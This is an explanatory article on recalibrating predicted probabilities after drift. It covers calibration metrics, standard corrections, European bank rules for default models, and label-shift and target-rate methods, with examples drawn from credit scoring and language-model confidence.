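# Recalibrating probabilities after drift: from credit scores to language-model confidence

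## What is recalibration, and what can drift after it?

Recalibration means correcting a predictive model's probabilities so that they match observed outcomes again, without changing the model itself. Lenders have long done this with models that predict loan defaults. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now raise the same problem because they can attach a confidence to each answer, and people read that confidence as a probability.

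A bank's model might give a loan a 5% chance of default, and a language model might give an answer with 90% confidence. Checking whether either number is right takes many cases. Of 1,000 loans scored at 5%, about 50 should default, and of 1,000 answers given at 90%, about 900 should be correct. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way at every score level.

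The *score* is the number the model gives a case before any correction, here the 5% or the 90%. (Some credit models output points instead, and lenders also use "calibration" for the step that ties points to probabilities, as in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Scorecard Calibration*.) The *outcome* is what the score should predict, coded 1 or 0. For loans, 1 means the borrower defaulted, which under the Basel Committee definition cited by Garcin and Stéphan (2021) in *Credit scoring using neural networks and SURE posterior probability calibration* includes being more than 90 days past due. For language models, 1 is the desirable outcome, a correct answer, and someone has to choose the rule for what counts as correct. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, list exact match with a reference answer, equivalence in meaning, and the verdict of another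 language model as possible rules.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases with outcome 1, such as a portfolio's default rate or a language model's accuracy on the questions it receives. The *calibration curve* gives the share of cases with outcome 1 at each value of the score. For a calibrated model, this share equals the score, so the curve is the diagonal.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model gives 900 borrowers a 1% chance of default and another 100 a 5% chance. All of the 100 default and none of the 900 do. The ranking is perfect, since every defaulter has a higher predicted risk than every borrower who repays. But the predictions add up to only 14 expected defaults (9 plus 5), and there are 100. A second model that gives all 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance is calibrated, because 10% of them default, but it can't help a lender choose between applicants.

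The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC* (also AUROC), the chance that a random case with outcome 1 has a higher score than a random case with outcome 0, with ties counting one half. The first model has an AUC of 1 and the second 0.5, the same as guessing. The first model is good enough for a lender who only wants to reject the riskiest tenth of applicants, but not for one who sets interest rates from the scores. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) warns about this second case, in which the ranking looks intact but the probabilities lead the lender to misprice risk.

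### Measuring the mismatch

The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $\bar s_b$ the average score and $\bar y_b$ the share with outcome 1. Take 100 answers from a language model:

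| Confidence | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.14.

Merging the two lower bins gives a bin with an average score of 0.58 and 56% correct answers. Its gap is 0.02, and the ECE drops to 0.10, even though the model and the answers haven't changed. The low bin was underconfident and the middle bin overconfident, so their errors mostly cancel in the merged bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out this danger for binned ECE in general.

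Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few cases and its observed frequency is noisy. Garcin and Stéphan plot the same corrected credit scores with 10 bins, where the calibration looks almost perfect, and with 50, where it is much less clear. Language models' stated confidence also tends to cluster at a few round values, such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly can shift a large share of the answers into a different bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports ECE values for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, that differ by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. ECE figures computed with different bins are therefore hard to compare.

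The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The two lending models above get nearly the same score, 0.0903 for the perfect ranker with wrong probabilities and 0.0900 for the calibrated model that cannot rank.

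Conversely, replacing every score with the base rate brings ECE close to zero but destroys all the information in the scores. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, therefore evaluates a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score of the same model on the same cases. A correction that uses only the score can't add information that distinguishes the cases, so if the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved.

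### Three standard corrections

A *correction* is a function that turns a score into a better probability. The analyst fits it on cases that have known outcomes and were not used to train the model. Two of the three standard corrections work on the log-odds of the score, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.9 at 5%. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

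**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature $T>0$:

$$g(p)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

With $T=2$, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and a default probability of 5% becomes 19%. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which corrects a model whose scores are too extreme in both directions. A temperature below 1 pushes scores away from 50%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the method for calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found that it often did better than more flexible methods. On one image classifier, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

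Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) uses this limit to show that if every score is above one half and accuracy is below it, the expected calibration error (ECE) stays above one half minus the accuracy at any temperature. This happens with small language models. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly while stating high confidence throughout. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the bound of 0.245.

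**Platt scaling** fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$g(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case $a=1/T$, $b=0$. The intercept shifts all log-odds by the same amount, so it can move scores across 50%. It lowered Gemma3-1B's ECE to 0.030. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, which is how lenders adjust for a new base rate.

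Platt scaling can only fit a straight line on the log-odds scale. Suppose outcome 1 occurs in 10%, 30% and 90% of cases scored at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. No straight line on that scale passes through all three points, so some error remains however much data is available.

**Isotonic regression** drops the formula and keeps only the requirement that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions $m$ it picks the one that minimises

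$$\sum_i \bigl(m(p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function. If five cases in order of score have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them and gives both their average. The corrected values are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. The method can repair any distortion that preserves order, including the three-point example that Platt scaling cannot correct. But in the five-case example, two cases with different scores now share one probability, and the correction assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only a few cases. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as the more powerful method but also the one more prone to overfitting.

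None of the three methods can correct the ranking when higher scores go with lower risk over part of the range. If borrowers scored at 70% default less often than those scored at 60%, isotonic regression can only give both groups the same probability.

The name "Platt scaling" needs care, because authors use it for two formulas. Platt designed the method for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs are unbounded numbers. Guo and colleagues apply it to a neural network's raw output before the sigmoid, which is the log-odds. Garcin and Stéphan put the probability itself into the formula, $\sigma(a p+b)$, and so, according to Berta and colleagues, does scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The difference matters most for small probabilities. Scores of 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold in risk but by only 0.009 as raw numbers, so with a slope of 5 the raw-probability version gives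 them corrected odds within 5% of each other. Nor can that version leave good scores alone: as *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes, no choice of its parameters returns the score unchanged. On the 832 experiments with classical models in CalArena's largest two-outcome benchmark, it made predictions worse on the whole. The log-odds version ranked among the three best methods when Berta and colleagues averaged over all their two-outcome benchmarks. (Ma and colleagues stretch the name further and use temperature scaling for some of their confidence measures under the Platt heading.)

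The best correction depends partly on how it is measured. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, found that isotonic regression, which fits a step function, was best on four of five models, while temperature scaling failed on scores that clustered in two peaks. Across nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta and colleagues found that smooth corrections generally beat step functions. Their benchmark deserves more weight, because the audit covers a single dataset and one of its two measures, binned ECE, tends to make step functions look better than they are. However, the benchmark does not cover language models. On Shen's 22 pairs of language model and task, Platt scaling and isotonic regression had similar ECE.

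Any strictly increasing correction leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so the AUC stays exactly the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is whenever the fitted slope is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair but does create ties. In Shen's experiments it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, which leaves a user fewer places to set a threshold. A correction therefore cannot make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.051, so its confidence was roughly right on average. But its AUC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to double-check.

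### What can drift

A correction reflects the cases used to fit it. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) split a set of MMLU questions in half and fitted Platt scaling for a Llama model on one half. The ECE on the other half fell from 0.183 to 0.090. Both halves came from the same source, but the cases a deployed model receives next year may not resemble those used to fit its correction.

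Let $x$ be the input (a loan application, or a question together with its prompt) and $y$ the outcome. Researchers classify drift by which part of the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays fixed.

*Label shift* is a change in the base rate, $P(y)$, while cases with the same outcome keep the same distribution of inputs, $P(x\mid y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of an epidemic in which more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. In lending, a recession might double the default rate from 10% to 20% while defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have missed a card payment, the chance that an applicant with a missed payment will default rises from 25% to 43%. A predicted default probability of 25%, which was right for that applicant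 before the recession, is now too low.

Clean examples for language models are harder to find. One could arise when a company starts answering repeat questions from a store of verified answers instead of sending them to the model. If this removes a random half of the questions the model would have got right and none of those it would have got wrong, a model that was 80% accurate would be 67% accurate on the remaining questions. The right answers as a group would still look the same as before, and so would the wrong ones.

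*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the chance of outcome 1 for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. A lender that starts advertising to self-employed people will receive a different mix of applications, even if each kind of applicant still defaults at the same rate. For a language model, covariate shift occurs when users change language or subject. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests this by fitting a correction on mathematics questions in some languages and applying it to others.

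Covariate shift leaves the probability of the outcome for each input unchanged, but it can still make a correction inaccurate. The correction uses only the score, which may leave out information about the input that affects the outcome. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on both arithmetic and legal questions, but is right on 95% of the arithmetic questions and 70% of the legal ones. With four arithmetic questions for every legal one, 90% of its answers are correct, which matches its stated confidence. If the mix changes to four legal questions for every arithmetic one, only 75% are correct.

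The remaining kind of drift, often called *concept shift* or *concept drift*, is a change in the relation between input and outcome, $P(y\mid x)$, that a new base rate does not explain. After interest rates rise, borrowers with variable-rate debts may default more often than before, while otherwise identical borrowers with fixed rates do not. A language model asked who leads a country may give the same answer with the same confidence after an election has made that answer wrong. An update to the model can have a similar effect, but is harder to handle because the scores change too.

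It is seldom possible to tell from real records which kind of drift occurred. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans that the US online lender LendingClub made in 2013, when 15.6% ended in default, and tested them on loans from 2016, when 23.3% did. The models ranked the newer loans by risk about as well as before, and a single shift of the intercept, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, removed most of the miscalibration. Label shift would produce this result, but so could several other changes, and Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the cause cannot be identified from the available data.

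## How do lenders recalibrate a default model?

The intercept shift that removed most of the miscalibration from the LendingClub scores needed only the default rate of the 2016 loans. A lender scoring applicants in 2016 could not have known that rate, because loans take time to default. Lenders therefore recalibrate using the known outcomes of a later group of borrowers or, if they have no such outcomes, a target default rate. That target may come from a long-run average, a forecast or a stress test.

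Most of the steps are the same in both situations. European rules describe them in detail for banks that use their own default models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The central text is the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). Banks must "make every effort to comply" with them. PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default. In its *Guide to internal models*, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) explains how it interprets the rules when it inspects a bank's models. In a press release the same day, the ECB (2026) stressed that its guides are not binding and create no new obligations.

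### The outcome and the cohort

The lender first defines what counts as a default, or outcome 1. A common choice is being 90 days past due at some point within 12 months. Under the EBA guidelines, which also use a one-year window, the default rate is the share of borrowers not in default on the first day who default at least once during the year. Borrowers who repay early or whose loans the bank sells stay in the denominator. If a bank has 1,000 borrowers who are not in default on 1 January, and 30 repay in full by March while 20 default during the year, the default rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, rather than 20/970.

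The definition of default has to stay the same across the records, or the default rate can jump even though borrowers behave as before. When the definition changes, banks have to adjust their older data to match. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026), an amended version of the EBA's separate guidelines on defining default applies from 19 October 2026. The amendment is minor and mainly concerns overdue payments in one type of factoring (the purchase of unpaid invoices). It keeps the existing 1% threshold for losses of value in debt restructurings.

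Next, the lender scores a cohort of borrowers from a later period than the training data, and then has to wait for the outcome window to close. For borrowers on the books on 1 January 2024, the outcomes are complete at the end of 2024, so the lender can fit a correction in early 2025. The lender cannot test that correction on the January 2025 cohort until the end of 2025, when the scores used to fit it are two years old.

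The cohort should resemble the bank's current borrowers. The EBA tells banks to compare the two groups on the range of borrowers covered, the definition of default, the main risk characteristics, economic conditions and lending standards. If the bank has changed its scoring method since the cohort was scored, it has to consider rescoring the cohort with the new method. If staff can override the model's grade, the bank calibrates after the overrides, because the probability is assigned to the final grade. No cohort can include outcomes for applicants the bank rejected, because the bank never observes them.

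The rule for training data is looser. They may contain a much larger share of defaulters than the real portfolio, so a bank with few defaults can train its model on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers. The model's scores may rank borrowers well, but on average they will be far too high for a portfolio where 2% default. The bank then has to recalibrate them to the portfolio's actual default rate, even if nothing has drifted.

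### The target default rate

Suppose a portfolio's default rate is 1.5% in eight years out of ten and 4% in the other two, so its long-run average is 2%. A lender estimating next year's probabilities would use 1.5% or 4%, depending on the forecast. A bank calculating its capital under the European rules has to use the long-run average, which keeps the requirement from shrinking in good years.

A model calibrated to 2% will look wrong in every year of this example. It predicts too many defaults in the eight good years and only half of the actual defaults in the two bad ones. So "calibrated" means something different here than it did earlier. The probabilities match outcomes over the economic cycle, but need not match them in any given period.

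The size of the yearly gaps also depends on how strongly the rating system reacts to the economy. In a recession, a highly reactive system moves many borrowers to worse grades, and its predictions stay fairly close to each year's defaults. In a less reactive system, borrowers keep their grades and the default rate within each grade rises, so a gap that would be alarming in a reactive system may be normal. The EBA requires banks to take this difference into account when they compare predictions with one year's outcomes.

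A bank may calibrate the same score one way for capital and another way for internal purposes, such as setting interest rates, if it can justify the difference and the ranking of grades stays the same.

The long-run average depends on which years it covers. The EBA guidelines start from the five most recent years and add earlier ones where these are needed for a representative mix of good and bad years. In the example, a bank with data from five good years would observe 1.5% and have to adjust the figure upwards. Where default rates follow the economy, the ECB expects the share of bad years in the data to be no smaller than their share over the last 20 years. It also compares the bank's long-run average with the average for cohorts from January 2008 to December 2018, a period that begins with the financial crisis. A bank whose average is lower has to justify or revise it, although the ECB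 does not treat the 2008–2018 average as a floor.

Banks normally give each year's default rate equal weight in the average, however many borrowers they had that year. For consumer loans and other retail lending, a bank may give recent years more weight if they predict losses better.

After correcting known biases upwards or downwards to reach its best estimate, the bank adds a *margin of conservatism*. The margin has three parts, which cover flaws in data and methods, changes such as looser lending standards, and ordinary estimation error. The first two can be zero, but the third must be positive. If the best estimate is 2.0% and the three parts are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 percentage points, the bank uses 2.3%. This figure is deliberately too high, so anyone testing the calibration itself should look at the 2.0%. The EBA lets banks leave the margin out for internal uses but does not accept it as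 a substitute for repairing the data.

### Fitting with known outcomes

If the cohort's outcomes are known, the lender can fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to them directly. In Platt scaling, a slope near 1 with a positive intercept means that every borrower's odds of default have risen by about the same factor. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too spread out, so predictions are too low for safe borrowers relative to risky ones.

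Both methods (with Platt scaling fitted by maximum likelihood, as usual) make the average corrected probability equal to the default rate of the fitting cohort. If that cohort comes from a year with 4% defaults and the target is 2%, the lender still has to shift the probabilities so that they average 2%. The ECB points out that this shift can understate risk if the cohort comes from a recession, when a reactive rating system puts many borrowers in risky grades. A bank that fits the shift on such a cohort can match the long-run average while giving each grade a probability below that grade's own long-run default rate.

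Many banks assign borrowers to grades, and their simplest correction is to set each grade's predicted default probability to that grade's long-run default rate. A bank can instead fit one function so that the average prediction across a whole segment of borrowers matches the segment's long-run rate. European rules allow both methods, but a bank that calibrates by grade must also run tests by segment, and vice versa.

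Calibrating grade by grade requires many defaults. A grade with 1,000 borrowers and a true default probability of 0.1% produces one default a year on average, and none in about 37% of years even if defaults are independent. Fitting the whole segment at once uses more defaults, but the ECB does not allow banks to choose an approach to get around a shortage of data in the grades. It expects them to make every reasonable effort to assemble long histories, including by regrading past borrowers with the current method.

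### Grades and later tests

If a correction produces a separate probability for each borrower, the lender usually then has to map those probabilities to rating grades. One grade might cover probabilities from 1.5% to 2.5% and assign 2% to every borrower in it. If most of those borrowers are near 2.4%, the grade understates their risk, and the ECB wants banks to check for this bias. Under 10% of default models skip the grades and use continuous probabilities, according to an EBA discussion paper on simplifying the credit-risk rules (2026). Even these models have to be tested on groups of borrowers with similar probabilities.

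Neither the correction nor the mapping may reverse the order of borrowers, although borrowers within one grade end up with the same probability.

The lender then tests the result on a cohort it did not use in the fit. European banks must review their estimates at least once a year, using thresholds and responses they set in advance. The review compares each grade's estimated default probability with its later defaults and checks whether the newest year of data changes the long-run average.

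The ECB treats gaps in the same direction across several neighbouring grades as a systematic error, even if no single gap is statistically significant. This is reasonable because, if each grade were equally likely to end up above or below its prediction, independently of the others, five grades would all end up above only about 3% of the time.

The ECB also suggests checking whether the probabilities rise too steeply from the best grade to the worst. The check uses the *implied AUC*, the AUC a model would have if its probabilities were exactly right. To compute it, a bank multiplies the number of borrowers in each grade by the grade's probability, treats the result as the number of defaulters and the rest as repayers, and calculates the AUC from these counts. It can then repeat the calculation with the observed long-run default rates and compare the two. If the first AUC is 0.85 and the second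 is 0.75, the probabilities separate the borrowers more sharply than the observed default rates do.

### When only the target rate is known

If a lender has its current borrowers' scores and a target default rate, but no outcomes for those borrowers, the standard method assumes label shift. Under this assumption, defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do repayers.

Let $p$ be the old base rate and $q$ the new one. Bayes' rule gives the old odds of default for a borrower with input $x$:

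$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under label shift, the first fraction on the right stays the same, and only the base-rate odds change, from $p/(1-p)$ to $q/(1-q)$. Dividing the new odds by the old ones therefore leaves

$$\text{new odds}=k\cdot\text{old odds},\qquad k=\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

A score $s$ becomes $ks/(1-s+ks)$. This adds $\log k$ to every borrower's log-odds, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept that can be calculated without individual outcomes.

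If the base rate rises from 2% to 4%, then $k=(0.04/0.96)/(0.02/0.98)\approx 2.04$:

| Old probability | Old odds | New odds | New probability | Plain doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0206 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.227 | 18.5% | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.06 | 75.4% | 120% |

Doubling closely approximates the formula for low probabilities but not for high ones, and the last doubled value is invalid because it is greater than 1.

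Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, says this is partly why the formula is popular in credit risk. Tasche also cites a textbook that traces a version for logistic regression back to at least 1979.

But the formula does not guarantee that the average corrected probability equals the target. For example, suppose a model gives only two scores. In the old cohort, one borrower in nine had a score of 10% and the others 1%, which gives the base rate of 2%. If the rate rises to 4% through label shift alone, the share of high-score borrowers must rise from 11% to 12%, because defaulters are more likely to have the high score. With that mix, the corrected probabilities of 2.0% and 18.5% average 4%. If 20% of the lender's current borrowers have the high score instead, the corrected probabilities average 5.3%. The lender can then tell, before anyone has defaulted, that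 the mix of scores has changed more than label shift can explain.

### Why a target does not determine the correction

Infinitely many sets of probabilities average 4%, so the lender can't choose one from that target alone. If 80% of borrowers are in the low-score group and 20% are in the high-score group, the lender could predict 4% for everyone. It could also predict 2% for the low-score group and 12% for the high-score group, or 0% and 20%. The implied AUCs of these three choices are 0.50, 0.71 and 0.92.

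Tasche's main point is that the target default rate supplies only one equation, while a correction needs a value for every score. Any method of choosing those values assumes something about how the borrowers have changed, and lenders can't confirm that assumption without outcomes. Tasche compares several of these methods.

*Capped scaling* multiplies every probability by the same factor, caps the results at 100%, and chooses the factor so that the average matches the target. This is close to assuming pure covariate shift, under which the old probabilities would still be right for each borrower. In the two-score example, the new mix of borrowers alone would raise the default rate from 2% to 2.8%, so scaling raises the probabilities by 43% to bring the average to 4%. The method predicts certain default for any borrower whose scaled probability reaches the cap, even if the old probability was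 far lower.

Under *factorizable joint shift*, the mix of inputs and the base rate can change together. The new frequency of each combination of input and outcome is the old frequency multiplied by two factors, one that depends only on the input and one that depends only on the outcome. The correction again multiplies the odds by a constant, but the constant is now chosen so that the average predicted probability matches the target. In the example, it is about 1.48 instead of 2.04. A lender who adjusts the model's intercept until the average matches is applying this correction.

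*Quasi moment matching* adds a second condition. The corrected probabilities must average to the target rate, and the AUC they imply for the current borrowers must equal the AUC in the old data. With two conditions, one version can solve for both parameters of the full Platt formula, $\sigma(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b)$, without any new outcomes. Roughly, the target rate sets the level of the probabilities and the AUC sets how far apart they are. A solution may not exist, or there may be more than one.

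Here are the results for the two-score example, where the AUC in the old cohort was 0.73:

| Correction | Low-score group | High-score group | Average | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.76 |
| Label shift | 2.0% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 0.76 |
| Capped scaling | 1.4% | 14.3% | 4.0% | 0.77 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.0% | 0.76 |
| Quasi moment matching | 1.8% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 0.73 |

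### Tasche's 17-grade example

Tasche's own example has 17 grades, numbered from 0 (safest) to 16, which is about as many as the large rating agencies use. In the old data, the average grade is 6.4 for repayers and 8.8 for defaulters, and the base rate is 1%. The target base rate is 5%. Tasche deliberately made the current portfolio very different from the old one, with an average grade of 4.8 and grades almost twice as spread out.

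Besides the average and the implied AUC, he reports the average square root of the probabilities, as a stand-in for capital. Required capital rises with the default probability, but more and more slowly, so two borrowers at 1% and 7% need less capital together than two at 4%, although the expected number of defaults is the same. For a given target, a correction that spreads the probabilities further apart tends to lower the requirement. The EBA discussion paper describes the same effect when lenders use continuous probabilities instead of grades, which can lower risk-weighted exposures. It also warns that finer distinctions are not inherently more accurate.

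| Method | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, no correction | 1.0% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Label shift | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| *Quasi moment matching:* | | | |
| Raw-probability formula | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| ROC-based | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |
| Two-parameter ROC-based | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.191 |
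| Log-odds formula | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
| Normal-distribution formula | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.192 |

(The raw-probability formula is the one Tasche calls Platt scaling. The ROC-based versions start from an assumed shape for the ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUC.)

The label-shift formula gives an average of 6.0% instead of the 5.0% target because, as in the two-score example, the label-shift assumption fails. Label shift from 1% to 5% would barely change the mix of grades, moving the average grade from 6.4 to 6.5, but the actual average is 4.8. Label shift would also leave the implied AUC unchanged, but here it rises from 0.80 to 0.93.

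Capped scaling and factorizable joint shift both hit 5%, so a lender who checked only the average would see nothing wrong. But their implied AUCs are 0.95 and 0.93, which would mean the model had become much better at telling defaulters from repayers, though no new outcomes support this. The AUCs are this high because both methods apply a steep correction to a portfolio with many more borrowers in the extreme grades. Capped scaling can also turn the riskiest grade into certain default, since the old probability there is 62% and any factor above about 1.6 raises it to 100%.

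The difference matters for capital. For the same expected number of defaults, the average square root of the default probabilities is 0.192 under the log-odds version of quasi moment matching, about 35% above the 0.142 under factorizable joint shift. Fixing both the average probability and the AUC does not fully determine the result, since the raw-probability formula also meets both conditions but gives 0.179.

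The example specifies no outcomes for the current portfolio, so it cannot show whether quasi moment matching is the most accurate method. A higher AUC can also be real. In the two-score example, if the old probabilities were still right for every borrower, the AUC would rise from 0.73 to 0.76 only because more borrowers now have the high score. Tasche argues that a constant AUC is a plausible assumption because, unlike the variance of the probabilities, it does not depend on the base rate. He also argues that the assumption is prudent, because a bank that wrongly assumes a constant AUC when separation has improved will hold too much capital, while a bank that wrongly assumes better separation will hold too little.

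This seems a good reason to prefer quasi moment matching when calculating a bank's capital. The reason is weaker for a lender setting interest rates, which loses money by overcharging safe borrowers as well as by undercharging risky ones. The lender can at least compute several corrections and see how much they differ for the borrowers it cares about. Once the year's outcomes are known, it can replace the assumed AUC with the observed one and fit the correction directly.

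## What must stay stable for a correction to remain valid?

A lender who fits a correction to last year's outcomes will use it on this year's borrowers. Suppose the correction matches the calibration curve of the fitting period, period 0, perfectly. In a later period $t$, it gives the right probabilities only if

$$P_t(y=1\mid s)=P_0(y=1\mid s)$$

at every score $s$ that occurs in period $t$. This is the assumption of *stable conditional calibration*. If a score occurs only in the later period, the correction has to extrapolate to it.

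The assumption allows both the base rate and the distribution of scores to change. Suppose a language model gives half of its answers a high score and half a low one, and 90% of the high-score answers and 50% of the low-score answers are correct. Its accuracy is 70%. Then the workload changes, and only 30% of answers get the high score. If accuracy at each score stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 62% and the old correction is still right. Applying the odds-shift formula in response to the lower accuracy would make the probabilities worse, reducing them to 86% and 41%, which average 55% across the new mix of answers instead of the actual 62%.

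The base rate can also stay the same while the curve moves, if more correct answers at one score make up for fewer at another.

### Hidden groups behind one score

Cases with the same score can belong to different groups, like the arithmetic and legal questions that all got 90% confidence in the earlier example. The groups can also be borrower segments or prompt templates. If $z$ stands for the group, the calibration curve is a weighted average:

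$$P_t(y=1\mid s)=\sum_z P_t(z\mid s)\;P_t(y=1\mid s,z)$$

The first factor is the share of group $z$ among the cases with score $s$. The second is how often outcome 1 occurs in that group at that score. A change in either can move the curve.

Suppose that among answers with a score of 0.9, those on easy tasks are correct 95% of the time and those on hard tasks 60% of the time. If 80% of these answers are on easy tasks, the correct probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If only 30% are, it is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705. A correction fitted on the first mix would still give 0.88, which is 17.5 percentage points too high, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of task has not changed.

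The correct value must stay between 0.60 and 0.95 if only the mix of groups changes, but it can fall outside that range if the success rates within the groups change.

Whether the correction stays valid depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks at a given score, which can differ a lot from the mix in the whole workload. If hard tasks get a score of 0.9 only a quarter as often as easy ones, a workload with equal numbers of both produces the 80/20 mix at that score. Hard tasks would have to grow to about 90% of the workload to produce the 30/70 mix. But a model update that gives hard tasks a score of 0.9 more often could produce the same mix with no change in the workload.

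*Grouping loss* measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns that a calibrated model's score is only the average true probability of all cases with that score, though it is commonly mistaken for each case's own probability. Under the Brier score, the grouping loss in the 80/20 example is 0.8 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.28² ≈ 0.02. The ECE can't detect it, because the corrected value of 0.88 is right on average. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models by comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with the same confidence. This gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, since the true probabilities may also vary within each subgroup.

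### What each kind of drift does to the curve

| What changes | Effect on the calibration curve | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (label shift) | Its log-odds all move by the same amount | Add a constant to the log-odds |
| Inputs (covariate shift), and the score captures all they reveal about the outcome | None | None |
| Inputs (covariate shift), and the score misses something relevant | It moves with the mix of inputs | Reweight old cases or correct each group separately |
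| Relation between inputs and outcome | It can move in any way | Refit on new outcomes |
| Ranking of scores by risk | It no longer rises everywhere | No increasing correction is enough |

Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that when label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for anything computed from them. If correct answers as a group keep the same distribution of inputs, they also keep the same distribution of scores. An analyst can therefore apply the odds shift to the score without looking at the inputs.

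The correction works even though the success rates and the mix of easy and hard tasks both change. Suppose label shift halves the odds of a correct answer in the 80/20 example. The success rate at a score of 0.9 falls from 95% to 90.5% for easy tasks and from 60% to 42.9% for hard ones, and the share of easy tasks falls from 80% to 75%. The weighted average falls from 88% to 78.6%, which exactly halves its odds.

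**Covariate shift and sufficiency.** Covariate shift is less convenient. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls it "fragile" because it can hold for the full inputs and fail for a summary of them, such as a score. Whether it carries over depends on whether the score is *sufficient*, which means that

$$P_0(y=1\mid s)=P_0(y=1\mid x)$$

In words, once the score is known, the rest of the input says nothing more about the outcome. Tasche proves that the calibration curve survives every possible covariate shift if and only if the score is sufficient. (The theorem leaves out shifts that bring in inputs with zero probability in the fitting period.)

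If the score is sufficient, all cases with the same score have the same chance of outcome 1, so their mix doesn't matter. If it is not, some set of inputs has a different chance of outcome 1 from other inputs with the same scores. If only this set occurs in a later period, the old curve is wrong, even though the chance of outcome 1 for each input hasn't changed and the shift is therefore a covariate shift.

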